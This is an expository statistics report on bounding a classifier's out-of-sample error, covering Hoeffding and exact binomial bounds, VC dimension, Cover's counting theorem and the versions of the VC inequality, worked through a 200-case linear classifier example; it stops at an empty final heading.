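# Estimating a classifier's out-of-sample error: capacity bounds on training error and k-fold cross-validation

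## Why does training error understate error on new cases?

A classifier uses a case's measured features to assign it a label. For example, it might predict rain or no rain from air pressure and cloud cover, or use the activity of two genes to label cells as treated or untreated. People usually build a classifier by gathering cases whose labels they already know and running a learning procedure, which picks a function that fits those cases well. They then need to know how often the function will mislabel new cases. The easiest estimate to compute is the training error, the share of the original cases that the function mislabels, but this estimate is usually too low.

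Statisticians correct for this understatement in two main ways. The first, based on Vapnik and Chervonenkis's 1971 work, adds to the training error a penalty for the capacity of the class of functions, which is roughly how many different labellings the class can produce. The second is cross-validation, which dates from papers by Stone and Geisser in the mid-1970s. Statisticians train the classifier on part of the sample, count its mistakes on the rest, and repeat with a different part held out each time.

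### Cases, rules and two error rates

Each case consists of d features and one of two labels. The n cases in the sample come independently from one population, an unknown probability distribution over feature-label pairs. The features may not determine the label. When two patients with identical measurements have different diagnoses, no function of those measurements can be right about both. A learning procedure takes the n labelled cases and returns a rule, which is a fixed function from features to labels. The usual score is zero-one loss, which is 1 for a misclassified case and 0 for a correct one, so a rule's average loss is the share of cases it gets wrong.

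The out-of-sample error, or risk, written R, is the probability that the trained rule mislabels a new case from the same population. The training error is the share of the n training cases that it mislabels. Statisticians also call this the resubstitution error or, as Braga-Neto (2009) notes in *Classification and Error Estimation for Discrete Data*, the apparent error. The optimism is R minus the training error. We can compute the training error from the sample, but computing R would require knowing the whole population, so in practice we estimate R or bound it from above. R is the error of the one rule trained on this sample. Braga-Neto distinguishes it from the procedure's average error over all samples of size n, a distinction that matters for cross-validation.

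The framework relies heavily on the assumption that examples are independent, which Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, calls its only assumption that nobody can verify. In his weather example, even a record of well-separated days only comes close to satisfying it.

The rest of this report uses one example. A sample has 200 cases with two features each. The procedure fits a linear classifier with an intercept by choosing numbers w₁, w₂ and b. The rule predicts one label when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive and the other label otherwise. It mislabels 40 of the 200 cases, a training error of 0.20. The allowed probability that a bound fails, delta, is 0.05. How far above 0.20 might R lie?

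### What selection does to the count

Suppose the labels are coin flips, so that every rule has R = 0.5, and someone tries 100 rules that guess independently of one another on 40 cases. Any single rule has a chance of about 0.008 of making 12 errors or fewer, but the chance that at least one of the 100 does so is about 0.57. Someone who keeps the best rule will therefore more likely than not report a training error of 0.30 or less for a useless rule. The errors were counted correctly, but the training error understates R because the same counts were used to choose the rule.

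A learning procedure makes the same kind of choice over a much larger set, often an infinite one. The simplest procedure returns the rule with the fewest training errors in some class. Let g be the rule in that class with the lowest out-of-sample error. The returned rule's training error is no higher than g's. Since g does not depend on the sample, its training error averages out to its out-of-sample error over repeated samples. That error is no higher than the returned rule's out-of-sample error, R, because g is the best in the class. The returned rule's average training error therefore cannot exceed its average R, so expected optimism cannot be negative.

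In a single sample, training error can be higher than test error. Sutherland (2025), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, fits polynomials of rising degree to noisy data from a cubic curve and measures their squared error. The straight line has a training error of 1.71 and a test error of 1.22. The cubic has a training error of 0.23 and a test error of 0.34. At degree 14, the training error is 0.00 and the test error is 778,473. Zero-one loss cannot exceed 1, but the gap between training and test error arises for the same reason.

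If we replace one training case with a fresh case from the population and retrain, the removed case is new to the retrained rule, so the chance of mislabelling it is the average out-of-sample error. While the case was in the sample, that chance was the average training error. The expected gap between the two errors, called expected optimism, is therefore how much including a case in the sample lowers the chance of mislabelling that case, averaged over the cases. It is small when replacing any one case barely changes the trained rule.

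The one-nearest-neighbour procedure responds to the training labels as strongly as a procedure can, because it gives each new case the label of the closest training case. Each training case is its own nearest neighbour, so the training error is zero whatever the labels are, unless two cases have the same features but different labels. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf (2008), in *Statistical Learning Theory*, work through a population in which the single feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each case has the label +1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, regardless of its feature value. The best possible rule always predicts +1 and has an error of 0.10. Nearest neighbour errs when a new case and its neighbour have different labels, which happens with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. With 200 training cases or two million, the training error is 0 and R is about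 0.18, so all of R is optimism.

*Introduction to Statistical Learning Theory*, by Bousquet, Boucheron and Lugosi, describes an unusable rule that reproduces every training label and gives the wrong label everywhere else. If the features determine the label and no exact feature value ever recurs, the rule's training error is 0 and its error on new cases, R, is 1. If the procedure may choose any function, such a rule is always available, so a training error of zero is compatible with any R.

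### A guarantee for a rule fixed in advance

None of this affects a rule that someone wrote down before looking at the cases. For such a rule each case is a flip of the same biased coin, with R as the probability of an error, and the number of errors among n cases follows the binomial distribution. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of errors can fall below R:

probability that (R − observed error) > t is at most exp(−2nt²).

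Set the right-hand side equal to delta and solve for t. With probability at least 1 − delta,

R ≤ observed error + √( ln(1/delta) / (2n) ).

For n = 200 and delta = 0.05, the margin is the square root of ln(20)/400, or 0.087. If a rule fixed in advance made 40 errors on the 200 cases, then R ≤ 0.287 with 95 per cent confidence. Bousquet and colleagues state the two-sided version, which replaces ln(1/delta) with ln(2/delta) and also limits how far R can lie below the observed error. Its margin here is 0.096. Neither margin depends on the population or the number of features, and halving either one takes four times as many cases.

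Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to the linear classifier in the example, because the procedure chose that classifier using the same 200 cases. The inequality requires the 200 outcomes to be independent coin flips with error probability R, and they no longer are. Schmidt (2023), in *Testing for Overfitting*, attributes the failure to the fact that different data would have produced a different rule. Whether case 12 counts as an error depends on where the line runs, and the line depends on case 7 and on case 12 itself.

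Bousquet and colleagues explain the same failure in terms of samples. For each fixed rule, the bound is false on a set of unlucky samples with total probability at most delta, and this set differs from rule to rule. In a rich class, almost any sample is unlucky for some rule, and a procedure that searches for low training error tends to find that rule. So 0.287 is not a valid upper bound on R for the trained classifier. R may well be lower, but the inequality doesn't guarantee it.

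### Holding cases out

The oldest fix is to split the sample, for example by setting aside 40 of the 200 cases at random, training on the other 160, and counting errors on the 40. Those 40 cases had no part in choosing the rule, so the coin-flip argument applies again. If the rule mislabels 8 of them, its observed error is 0.20, as before. Hoeffding's margin for 40 cases is 0.194, so R ≤ 0.394.

One can do better, because the distribution of the count is known exactly and there is no need to approximate it. The exact bound, which Clopper and Pearson introduced in 1934, is the largest error rate under which so few errors would still not be too surprising. *Available Guardrails* defines it in just this way: *Available Guardrails* (2026), a study of how to certify classifiers that may abstain, takes the largest rate consistent with the observed errors. To find it, try out candidate values u.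 If R were 0.30, 8 or fewer errors in 40 would turn up with probability 0.11, which is too often to rule 0.30 out at delta = 0.05. As u rises the probability falls, and it reaches 0.05 at the solution of

Σ (j = 0 to 8) C(40, j) uʲ (1 − u)⁴⁰⁻ʲ = 0.05,

which is u = 0.332. Hence R ≤ 0.332 with 95 per cent confidence. Software usually gets the number from a beta distribution: for x errors in m cases, with x below m, the bound is the (1 − delta) quantile of the beta distribution with parameters x + 1 and m − x, here 9 and 32. *RubricWorld* (2026), which optimises the rubrics that language models use for grading, computes its error bounds with this formula and points out that the beta distribution is only a computing device, with no prior belief behind it.

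| Errors observed on cases not used for training | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 0.287 | 0.252 |
| 8 of 40 | 0.394 | 0.332 |
| 0 of 40 | 0.194 | 0.072 |

The exact bound improves most on Hoeffding's when errors are few, because a count of rare errors varies less from sample to sample than a count of common ones, and Hoeffding's margin doesn't account for this. The textbook interval, the observed error plus or minus two standard deviations, fails in the last row. With no errors, the estimated standard deviation is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point. Langford objects to the textbook interval for this reason.

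Langford considers the exact bound essentially as tight as possible, since for a large enough true error it fails in a fraction delta of samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), a position paper on small evaluations of language models, describes the two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval as exact but often conservative. Both are right, because errors come in whole numbers, so the chance of failure can equal delta only at particular values of R and is lower at the others. A 95 per cent interval therefore has coverage of at least 95 per cent, and typically somewhat more.

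Part of the real drawback of holding out cases is that the held-out set is small. *Available Guardrails* uses the binomial calculation to find, before any errors are counted, how likely a rule is to be certified. In the example, the rule can make at most 6 errors on the 40 cases if it is to be certified at R ≤ 0.30 with delta = 0.05. If its true R is 0.20, it will manage this only 29 per cent of the time, so a good rule would usually fail the test because there are too few cases.

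Holding out more cases would help with that but hurt the training. Langford notes that for some natural pairs of problem and procedure, training on the held-out cases too would have reduced the true error from 0.5, which is pure guessing, to 0. Those pairs are extreme, and a linear classifier with two features will probably lose little by training on 160 cases instead of 200. But the bound of 0.332 applies to the rule trained on 160. Retraining on all 200 produces a new rule, very likely a slightly better one, and leaves no held-out cases to test it on. The bound also assumes that the 40 held-out cases are used only once. Ghane and Braga-Neto (2021) stress in *Generalized Resubstitution for Classification Error Estimation* that a test set stops being independent of a classifier when people go back to it while improving that classifier.

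### Two corrections that keep all the cases in use

With the capacity correction, the classifier can be trained on all 200 cases, but the margin is wider than Hoeffding's margin for one fixed rule. The wider margin holds for every rule in the class at once (a uniform bound), and so for whichever rule training picks. The bound has the form R ≤ training error + penalty, where the penalty shrinks as n grows and increases with the capacity of the class. Vapnik and Chervonenkis measured capacity by what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. Counting the rules would not work here, because there are infinitely many lines in a plane. Ghane and Braga-Neto give the VC dimension of linear classifiers as d + 1, which is 3 in the example.

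Cross-validation repeats the held-out test until every case has been held out once. Abou-Moustafa and Szepesvári (2017), in *An a Priori Exponential Tail Bound for k-Folds Cross-Validation*, describe the standard procedure. It divides the sample into k folds of equal size. For each fold, it trains a classifier on the other k − 1 folds and records the share of the held-out fold that the classifier mislabels. The estimate is the average of the k shares, which equals the total number of held-out errors divided by n. Setting k = n makes each fold a single case and gives leave-one-out. With k = 5, the example yields five linear classifiers, each trained on 160 cases and tested on the remaining 40. People then usually train a sixth classifier on all 200 cases and use that one instead of any of the five.

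## How does a capacity bound turn training error into a guarantee?

For each rule in a class, Hoeffding's bound fails on some samples. A capacity bound keeps the total probability of these samples small across all the rules, so with high probability Hoeffding's bound holds for whichever rule training returns. Keeping that total small is difficult when the class contains infinitely many rules.

### A finite list of rules

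Start with a class of N rules that someone wrote down before seeing the sample. For any one of them, the probability that R exceeds the training error by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²). The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, a fact known as the union bound. Hence

probability that some rule on the list has R − training error > t is at most N exp(−2nt²).

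Setting the right-hand side equal to delta and solving for t gives a statement about the whole list. With probability at least 1 − delta, every rule on it satisfies

R ≤ training error + √( (ln N + ln(1/delta)) / (2n) ).

Because the bound holds for all N rules at once, it holds for whichever rule the procedure picks, however the procedure uses the sample. With n = 200 and delta = 0.05, the margin is 0.087 for a single rule, 0.138 for 100 rules, and 0.205 for a million. The margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so the bound can still be useful for large classes.

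The union bound is loose when rules resemble one another. It adds up their chances of failure as if no two rules ever failed on the same sample, but two nearly identical lines misclassify nearly the same cases and so fail on nearly the same samples. With infinitely many lines, the sum is infinite. Counting only the lines a computer can represent gives a finite bound, but one that depends on numerical precision. If w₁, w₂ and b are each stored in 32 bits, there are at most 2⁹⁶ lines, and the formula gives a margin of 0.417. Storing the same classifier with more bits would increase the margin, so the number of representable lines can't be the right thing to count.

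### Counting labellings instead of rules

The training error depends on a rule only through the labels it gives to the n cases, so two lines that put the same cases on the same sides make the same training errors. Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, therefore counted dichotomies, the different ways a class of rules can assign two labels to m given points, of which there are at most 2ᵐ. The growth function, written S(m) here, is the largest number of dichotomies the class can produce on any set of m points.

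Two of their examples show how much S(m) can differ between classes. The first class contains the rules that label points on a line "yes" up to some threshold and "no" beyond it. There are infinitely many thresholds, but they can split m points in only m + 1 ways, so S(m) = m + 1. The second class contains every rule that labels an open subset of the interval from 0 to 1 "yes" and the rest "no". These rules can pick out any subset of m points in the interval, so S(m) = 2ᵐ for every m.

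A class shatters a set of m points if it produces all 2ᵐ dichotomies on them, and its VC dimension h is the size of the largest set it shatters. The thresholds have h = 1, because no threshold labels the larger of two points "yes" and the smaller "no". The open sets have infinite h. Finding one set of h points that the class shatters shows that the dimension is at least h, but showing that it is no more than h requires ruling out every set of h + 1 points. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) makes the same point about the growth function, where establishing its value requires both a lower and an upper bound.

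By definition, S(m) is below 2ᵐ once m exceeds h. It might seem that it could stay only just below. In fact it drops to a polynomial, by a result usually called Sauer's lemma:

S(m) ≤ C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, h), which is at most (em/h)ʰ when m ≥ h.

The proof is by induction on the number of points, m. Suppose that a dichotomies of the first m − 1 points extend to the last point in only one way, and b extend in both ways. The class then produces a + 2b dichotomies on all m points, or (a + b) + b. The a + b dichotomies come from a class of dimension at most h on m − 1 points, so the lemma for m − 1 points bounds their number by the sum of C(m − 1, i) from i = 0 to h. The b dichotomies have dimension at most h − 1, because if they shattered h points, the class would shatter those points and the last one together, which is h + 1 points and exceeds its dimension. So b is at most the sum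 of C(m − 1, i) from i = 0 to h − 1. Adding the two sums with Pascal's rule, C(m, i) = C(m − 1, i) + C(m − 1, i − 1), gives the lemma for m points.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved this with a polynomial of degree h + 1, and in 1972 Sauer and Shelah separately published the version with degree h. In both versions, the growth function either equals 2ᵐ for every m or is bounded by a polynomial, so it cannot grow like 2 to the power √m. When h is finite, ln S(m) grows only about as fast as h ln m.

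### How many ways can a hyperplane split m points?

For linear classifiers we can do better than Sauer's lemma, because an exact count exists. With d features and an intercept,

S(m) = 2 × [ C(m − 1, 0) + C(m − 1, 1) + … + C(m − 1, d) ].

*Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (Cover, 1964) gives a proof and lists several earlier ones. Cover and Efron trace the underlying geometry to Steiner, who proved the two- and three-dimensional cases in 1826, and to Schläfli, who extended them to d dimensions.

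The derivation is short in the form that Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives it. Consider first hyperplanes through the origin, with D weights and no intercept, and let L(m, D) be the number of dichotomies they produce on m points. Add one more point. If some hyperplane that produces a given dichotomy of the old points can pass through the new point, then nudging it slightly puts the new point on either side, and the old dichotomy becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so the number of dichotomies that double is L(m, D − 1). Hence

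L(m + 1, D) = L(m, D) + L(m, D − 1), with L(1, D) = 2.

Unrolling this recurrence gives L(m, D) = 2 × [ C(m − 1, 0) + … + C(m − 1, D − 1) ]. An intercept is the weight of an extra feature that always equals 1. Substituting D = d + 1 therefore gives the formula above.

The count holds for points in general position, meaning that no hyperplane contains more than d of them. In the plane, this means no three points lie on one line. Other arrangements never allow more dichotomies, because a hyperplane that touches none of the points still splits them the same way after they move slightly, and a sufficiently small movement can bring them into general position. Three points on one line allow only six dichotomies, because no line separates the middle point from the outer two.

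Lines can produce 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 labellings of three points at the corners of a triangle, which is all of them. With four points, they can produce only 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16. If the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral, the two missing labellings give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, the two missing labellings give the inner point one label and the outer three the other. Lines in the plane therefore have h = 3.

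The same calculation works for any d. With m = d + 1, the formula gives 2 × 2ᵈ, which is the total number of labellings. With m = d + 2, it gives 2ᵈ⁺² − 2, which is two fewer than the total, so h = d + 1.

We can also prove this directly, without counting. To shatter d + 1 points, take the origin and the d points that lie one unit along each axis. For any labels s₀, s₁, …, s_d, each +1 or −1, set b = s₀/2 and let the weight of feature i be sᵢ. The score is then s₀/2 at the origin, which has the sign of s₀, and sᵢ + s₀/2 at the i-th axis point, which has the sign of sᵢ.

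For any d + 2 points xᵢ, we can find numbers γᵢ, not all zero, such that Σγᵢxᵢ = 0 and Σγᵢ = 0, because these are d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns. Then Σγᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) = 0 for every choice of weights w and intercept b. Suppose some linear rule gave a positive score to exactly those points with γᵢ > 0. Their terms would be positive, and there is at least one such term because the γᵢ add up to zero without all being zero. None of the other terms would be negative, so the sum would be positive. This contradicts its being zero, so no linear rule produces this labelling.

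Cover also drew a rule of thumb from the formula: exactly half of all labellings are linearly separable when m is twice the number of weights, counting the intercept. For example, six points in the plane have 64 labellings, of which 32 are linearly separable. With 200 cases and 99 continuous features, a linear classifier could half of the time fit labels decided by coin flips with no training error.

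### Why the sample's own dichotomies will not do

Two hundred points in the plane allow at most 39,802 dichotomies, but this count cannot simply be used as N in the union bound. Choosing one line to represent each dichotomy and setting N = 39,802 would give a margin of 0.184. Górriz, Ramirez and Suckling (2019) take this step for linear classifiers of brain images in *On the computation of distribution-free performance bounds*. With 120 cases, two weights and no intercept, they obtain a margin of 0.188, well below the one from Vapnik's theory.

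The class of all functions shows that this step is not valid. Suppose the features determine the label and no two cases have exactly the same features. On 200 cases the class produces 2²⁰⁰ dichotomies. Using this number in the union bound gives a margin of 0.595, so a rule with no training errors should have R ≤ 0.595 in at least 95 per cent of samples. But for every sample the class contains the memorising rule from the previous section, which has a training error of 0 and an R of 1.

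This argument has two flaws. First, Hoeffding's inequality applies to a rule fixed before the cases arrive, but here the choice of representatives depends on the cases. Second, even a valid statement about the representatives would not cover the other rules in the class. Rules that agree on the sample have the same training error, but their values of R can differ widely because R depends on labels at points outside the sample. For lines, these flaws may have little effect, and the margin that Górriz and colleagues give could well hold for most populations, but their argument doesn't establish it.

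### An imagined second sample

Vapnik and Chervonenkis solved the problem by replacing each rule's R with its error on a second sample of n cases from the same population, independent of the first. Like the training error, this error depends on only finitely many labels. Nobody has to collect the second sample, so von Luxburg and Schölkopf's *Statistical Learning Theory* and other texts call it a ghost sample.

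Suppose that the first sample is unlucky, so that for some rule the training error and R differ by more than t. Choose such a rule by looking at the first sample only. As far as the second sample is concerned, this rule was fixed in advance. Its error there has mean R and variance at most 1/(4n). By Chebyshev's inequality, it lands within t/2 of R with probability at least 1 − 1/(nt²), which is at least one half if nt² ≥ 2. For n = 200 that means t ≥ 0.1. When it does land there, the rule's errors on the two samples differ by at least t/2. So at least half of the time that the first sample is unlucky, the two samples visibly disagree about some rule:

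probability that some rule has |R − training error| > t is at most 2 × the probability that some rule's errors on the two samples differ by at least t/2.

The right-hand side no longer involves R. It depends only on the labels that the rules give to 2n cases, so it stays the same if we keep just one rule from each group that agrees on all 2n.

The next step is to shuffle cases between the two samples. All 2n cases come independently from one population, so swapping the case in position i of the first sample with the case in position i of the second doesn't change the probability of a disagreement. We can therefore draw the 2n cases, pair them by position, and toss a coin for each pair to decide which member goes into which sample. Once the cases are drawn, the class has at most S(2n) dichotomies on them, all fixed before any coin is tossed. The only remaining randomness is in the coin tosses,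 which are independent of how we chose the representatives, so we can apply the union bound.

The remaining step is to bound the chance that the coins divide one dichotomy's errors very unevenly. A pair on which the rule is right twice or wrong twice adds nothing to the difference between the two samples' error rates. A pair with one error adds +1/n or −1/n with equal probability. These n terms are independent, so by Hoeffding's inequality the difference reaches t/2 with probability at most 2 exp(−nt²/8). For example, suppose a rule errs on 80 of 400 cases. A random division into two halves of 200 puts 40 errors in each on average, with a standard deviation of about 4. A division into 20 training errors and 60 errors in the imagined sample would be five standard deviations from that average.

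Multiply by the number of dichotomies and by the 2 from the comparison of samples. This gives the 1971 inequality, valid when nt² ≥ 2:

probability that some rule has |R − training error| > t is at most 4 S(2n) exp(−nt²/8).

Setting this equal to delta gives, with probability at least 1 − delta and for every rule in the class at once,

R ≤ training error + √( 8 × (ln S(2n) + ln(4/delta)) / n ).

The imagined sample loosens the bound in two ways. First, we count dichotomies on 400 points instead of 200, which for lines in the plane raises the count from 39,802 to 159,602. This hardly matters because the margin depends on the logarithm of the count. Second, the exponent is sixteen times weaker than Hoeffding's, which makes the margin four times as wide for the same count. For the class of all functions, S(2n) is 2^(2n) and the bound exceeds 1, which is correct because no guarantee is possible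 for this class.

### One theorem, many constants

Vapnik and Chervonenkis had a draft of their results in July 1966, announced them in 1968 and published the proofs in 1971. Since then the inequality has appeared with a confusing variety of constants. These are some of the bounds on the probability that, for some rule in the class, R and the training error differ by more than t:

| Version | Upper bound on the probability |
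|---|---|
| Vapnik and Chervonenkis | 4 S(2n) exp(−nt²/8) |
| Vapnik's later form, in Górriz and colleagues | 4 (2en/h)ʰ exp(−nt²) |
| Ghane and Braga-Neto | 8 (n + 1)ʰ exp(−nt²/32) |
| Devroye's 1982 theorem | 4e⁸ S(n²) exp(−2nt²) |

All four bounds are versions of the same result, but their proofs lose tightness in different places. The form with 32 in the exponent comes from a proof that tosses the coins and then bounds each sample's part of the difference separately. One of the two parts must be at least half the difference, so the proof halves t again, but it counts dichotomies on only n points. This proof is popular in textbooks because it is easy to follow.

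Vapnik's later form is the one that people most often quote as "the VC bound". Solved for the margin, it reads

R ≤ training error + √( (h × (ln(2n/h) + 1) + ln(4/delta)) / n ).

The improvement from t²/8 to t² can come from two refinements. The first is to replace Chebyshev's inequality, which is loose here, with the fact that a binomial count is at or above its mean, give or take one case, at least half of the time. This lets us compare the two samples at nearly the full distance t instead of t/2, with a shift of 1/n in t that the quoted form leaves out. The second is that errors split between the two halves of a fixed pool of 2n cases vary less than independent errors do, because an error that goes to one half cannot also go to the other.

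Devroye made the second sample much larger, n² − n cases. The error on it is then almost equal to R, and the exponent becomes −2nt², the best possible and the same as for a single fixed rule. If the count is polynomial in the number of points, counting on n² points only doubles its logarithm. Catoni's *Improved Vapnik Cervonenkis bounds* allows a second sample of any size and avoids symmetrisation. Its constants are better in numerical examples, and the cases must be independent but need not share a distribution.

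Alexander proved a bound in 1984 that removes the factor ln n from the penalty. This is an improvement in theory but not in practice, because the bound is tighter than Devroye's only when n exceeds 2⁶¹⁴⁴.

For linear classifiers, any version that replaces S by a polynomial in h is also looser than it needs to be. For 400 points in the plane, Cover's formula gives 159,602 dichotomies, while Sauer's lemma with h = 3 gives an upper bound of 10,667,001. The true count grows like mᵈ, but the lemma's bound grows like mᵈ⁺¹.

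### What the guarantee covers and what it assumes

Devroye and Wagner (1976), in *A Distribution-Free Performance Bound in Error Estimation*, were early to spell out what this means for someone who has trained a linear classifier and knows only its training error. They treat the two labels separately. Let nᵢ be the number of training cases with label i, and compare the share of them that the classifier mislabels with the probability that it mislabels a new case of that label. The probability that these differ by t or more is at most

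4 (1 + 2ᵈ nᵢᵈ) exp(−nᵢt²/8).

This is the 1971 inequality with S(m) replaced by mᵈ + 1. The replacement is safe for two or more features. In the plane, for example, the true count is m² − m + 2. For a single feature it is slightly too small, because a threshold rule may put either label on the upper side, giving 2m dichotomies. The result was already known for d = 1, but the general case had been open until then. Devroye and Wagner extended it to more than two labels and to the overall error rate. For the overall rate, their exponent contains t³ instead of t², because they bound each label's error separately and a rare label may have few cases. With two labels, each dichotomy of the cases corresponds to exactly one pattern of errors, so the 1971 inequality applies directly to the overall error.

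The bound holds whatever the two distributions are and however the statistician chose the weights. It therefore covers rules found by minimising training error, minimising squared error, stopping training early, or drawing the line by eye. It also applies to the particular rule trained on this sample, rather than to the procedure's average performance. Calculating it requires only n, d, delta and the number of training errors.

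The capacity bound also applies to curved boundaries that are linear in some fixed set of transformed features. A quadratic boundary in two features is a linear rule in x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂, so the number of features d becomes 5 and the VC dimension h is at most 6.

The bound makes few assumptions, but people can break them without noticing. The cases must be independent draws from the population in which the classifier will be used, and the class must be fixed before anyone looks at the data. If an analyst tries all pairs out of 50 features and keeps the pair with the lowest training error, the class is the union of the lines in all 1,225 planes, and the analyst has to add ln 1,225, about 7.1, to ln S(2n). The 95 per cent means that the bound holds for every rule in the class in at least 95 per cent of samples. It does not mean that, given a training error of 0.20, R has a 95 per cent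 chance of lying below the calculated bound.

### How much of the penalty is unavoidable?

A penalty that must hold for every population has to cover the worst one. One bad population consists of h equally likely points that the class shatters, with a fair coin flip deciding each case's label. Any rule then has R = 0.5. The rule with the lowest training error predicts whichever label happened to be more common at each point, and that label's share exceeds one half by chance. With about n/h cases at each point, the training error falls below 0.5 by 0.4 × √(h/n) on average. For lines in the plane (h = 3) and 200 cases, this gives a training error of about 0.451. So no penalty that depends only on n, h and delta can be of smaller order than √(h/n).

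In the worst case, no procedure does much better than minimising training error. Suppose the fair coins are replaced with slightly biased ones, which land on +1 with probability 0.55 at some of the three points and 0.45 at the others. The best rule has an error of 0.45. With about 67 cases at each point, the more common label in the sample is the wrong one about a fifth of the time, and each wrong guess adds 0.10 to the error at that point. The excess over the best rule is therefore about 0.02 on average. No procedure has a lower error than following the majority when averaged over all eight ways of assigning the biases, so every procedure has an average excess of at least about 0.02 for at least one assignment.

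Devroye and Lugosi turned this construction into a general theorem in 1995. For any L strictly between 0 and 0.5, any procedure and any large enough n, there is a population on which the best rule in the class has error L and the procedure's expected excess error is at least a constant times √(L(h − 1)/n). The constant is tiny, but the order matches the upper bounds up to a logarithmic factor. If the class has infinite VC dimension, then for any procedure and any n, there is a population on which the procedure's expected error is at least about 0.18, even though the class contains a perfect rule.

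These populations are contrived, though. All the probability sits on h points that the class can label in every possible way, and the bias of the coins is set just too small to detect with n cases. A hundred times as many cases from the same population would make the biases obvious, so the worst case at that sample size is a different population.

Real problems can be easier than the worst case in several ways. The error may be low, for example, as the factor L in the lower bound suggests. Suppose that training picks a rule from the earlier list of 100 that makes no errors on 200 cases. A rule with R above t makes no errors on n cases with probability at most (1 − t)ⁿ, which is below exp(−nt). The union bound then gives R ≤ 0.038, whereas the general formula gave a margin of 0.138. The penalty now shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n. For an infinite class that contains a perfect rule, the corresponding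 rate is h/n, up to a logarithmic factor, and this too is the best possible in the worst case.

The population may also produce far fewer dichotomies than the growth function allows. Vapnik and Chervonenkis showed that, for a given population, training errors converge to true errors uniformly over the class exactly when the average logarithm of the number of dichotomies on n cases grows more slowly than n. Convex regions of the plane, for example, can shatter any number of points on a circle, so their VC dimension is infinite and the distribution-free bound is useless. But if the features have a probability density, most points in a large sample lie inside the convex hull of the others. The number of dichotomies then grows more slowly than any exponential, so training errors still converge uniformly to true errors.

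Linear classifiers with continuous features do not benefit in this way, because their samples are in general position with probability one, and every such sample has exactly the number of dichotomies given by Cover's formula. If a population is easy for them, the reason must be how its labels are distributed. Most of the 39,802 dichotomies of 200 cases have error rates so high that training would never return them, but the union bound still counts them all.

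## How large is the capacity correction for a linear classifier?

The capacity correction is the amount that a uniform bound adds to the training error. We can now calculate it for the running example, which has 200 cases, two features, a training error of 0.20 and delta = 0.05. Vapnik's later form needs two numbers. Lines in the plane produce at most 159,602 dichotomies on 400 points, and the logarithm of that count is 11.98. The allowance for failure, ln(4/0.05), is 4.38. The correction is therefore

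√( (11.98 + 4.38) / 200 ) = 0.286,

and R ≤ 0.486 with 95 per cent confidence. The classifier got four fifths of its training cases right, and the bound shows only that it does slightly better than a coin on new ones.

Other versions of the theorem give very different answers for the same sample:

| Version | Correction | Upper bound on R |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding, for one rule fixed in advance | 0.087 | 0.287 |
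| Vapnik's later form, exact count | 0.286 | 0.486 |
| Devroye's 1982 theorem, exact count | 0.290 | 0.490 |
| Vapnik's later form, VC dimension only | 0.332 | 0.532 |
| 1971 inequality, exact count | 0.809 | vacuous |
| Ghane and Braga-Neto's version | 1.832 | vacuous |

The data and the class of rules are the same in every row below the first, so the differences come only from how tight each proof is. Whether "the VC bound is vacuous" for some problem can therefore depend on which version the writer used. Vapnik's later form leaves out a shift of 1/n, and including it would raise 0.286 to 0.291. Devroye's theorem leaves out nothing and gives almost the same value, so about 0.29 is a fair figure for what theory guarantees here.

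That is still a poor result compared with holding cases out. Eight errors on 40 held-out cases gave R ≤ 0.332, though for a rule trained on only 160 cases. More data would not make the capacity correction smaller than the hold-out margin. If we hold out a fifth of n cases, Hoeffding's margin is √(7.5/n). The capacity correction is √((ln S(2n) + 4.4)/n), and for lines in the plane the numerator is already 16.4 at n = 200 and keeps growing. So the capacity bound can be lower only if training on the extra fifth of the cases reduces the error by more than the difference between the two margins.

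### How many cases does a small correction need?

The next table gives the correction from Vapnik's later form at delta = 0.05 for linear classifiers with an intercept. The first number in each cell uses the exact count of dichotomies and the second uses only the VC dimension, h = d + 1.

| Cases | One fixed rule | d = 1 | d = 2 | d = 5 | d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.122 | 0.322 / 0.395 | 0.387 / 0.447 | 0.517 / 0.561 | 0.654 / 0.688 |
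| 200 | 0.087 | 0.235 / 0.291 | 0.286 / 0.332 | 0.389 / 0.422 | 0.499 / 0.524 |
| 500 | 0.055 | 0.155 / 0.194 | 0.191 / 0.223 | 0.264 / 0.287 | 0.344 / 0.361 |
| 1,000 | 0.039 | 0.113 / 0.142 | 0.140 / 0.164 | 0.196 / 0.213 | 0.257 / 0.269 |
| 3,000 | 0.022 | 0.068 / 0.086 | 0.085 / 0.100 | 0.121 / 0.131 | 0.160 / 0.168 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.039 / 0.050 | 0.049 / 0.058 | 0.071 / 0.077 | 0.094 / 0.099 |

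With two features, we need about 3,000 cases to get a correction of 0.1 if we use the VC dimension, and about 2,100 if we use the exact count. With the 1971 constants, we would need about 20,500. For a rule fixed in advance, 150 cases are enough.

Halving the correction takes more than four times as many cases, because the number of dichotomies grows with the sample. Reducing it from 0.286 to 0.140, for example, takes five times as many. Higher confidence increases the correction only slightly. Lowering delta from 0.05 to 0.001 raises it from 0.286 to 0.318 in the running example, because most of the numerator comes from the dichotomies.

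The table also shows that a more flexible classifier has a larger correction. A quadratic boundary in two features counts as d = 5, so at 200 cases its correction is 0.389, compared with 0.286 for a straight line. Its bound is therefore lower only if its training error is more than 0.10 below the straight line's. With ten features and 200 cases, even a classifier with no training errors has a bound of 0.499.

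### When the training error is close to zero

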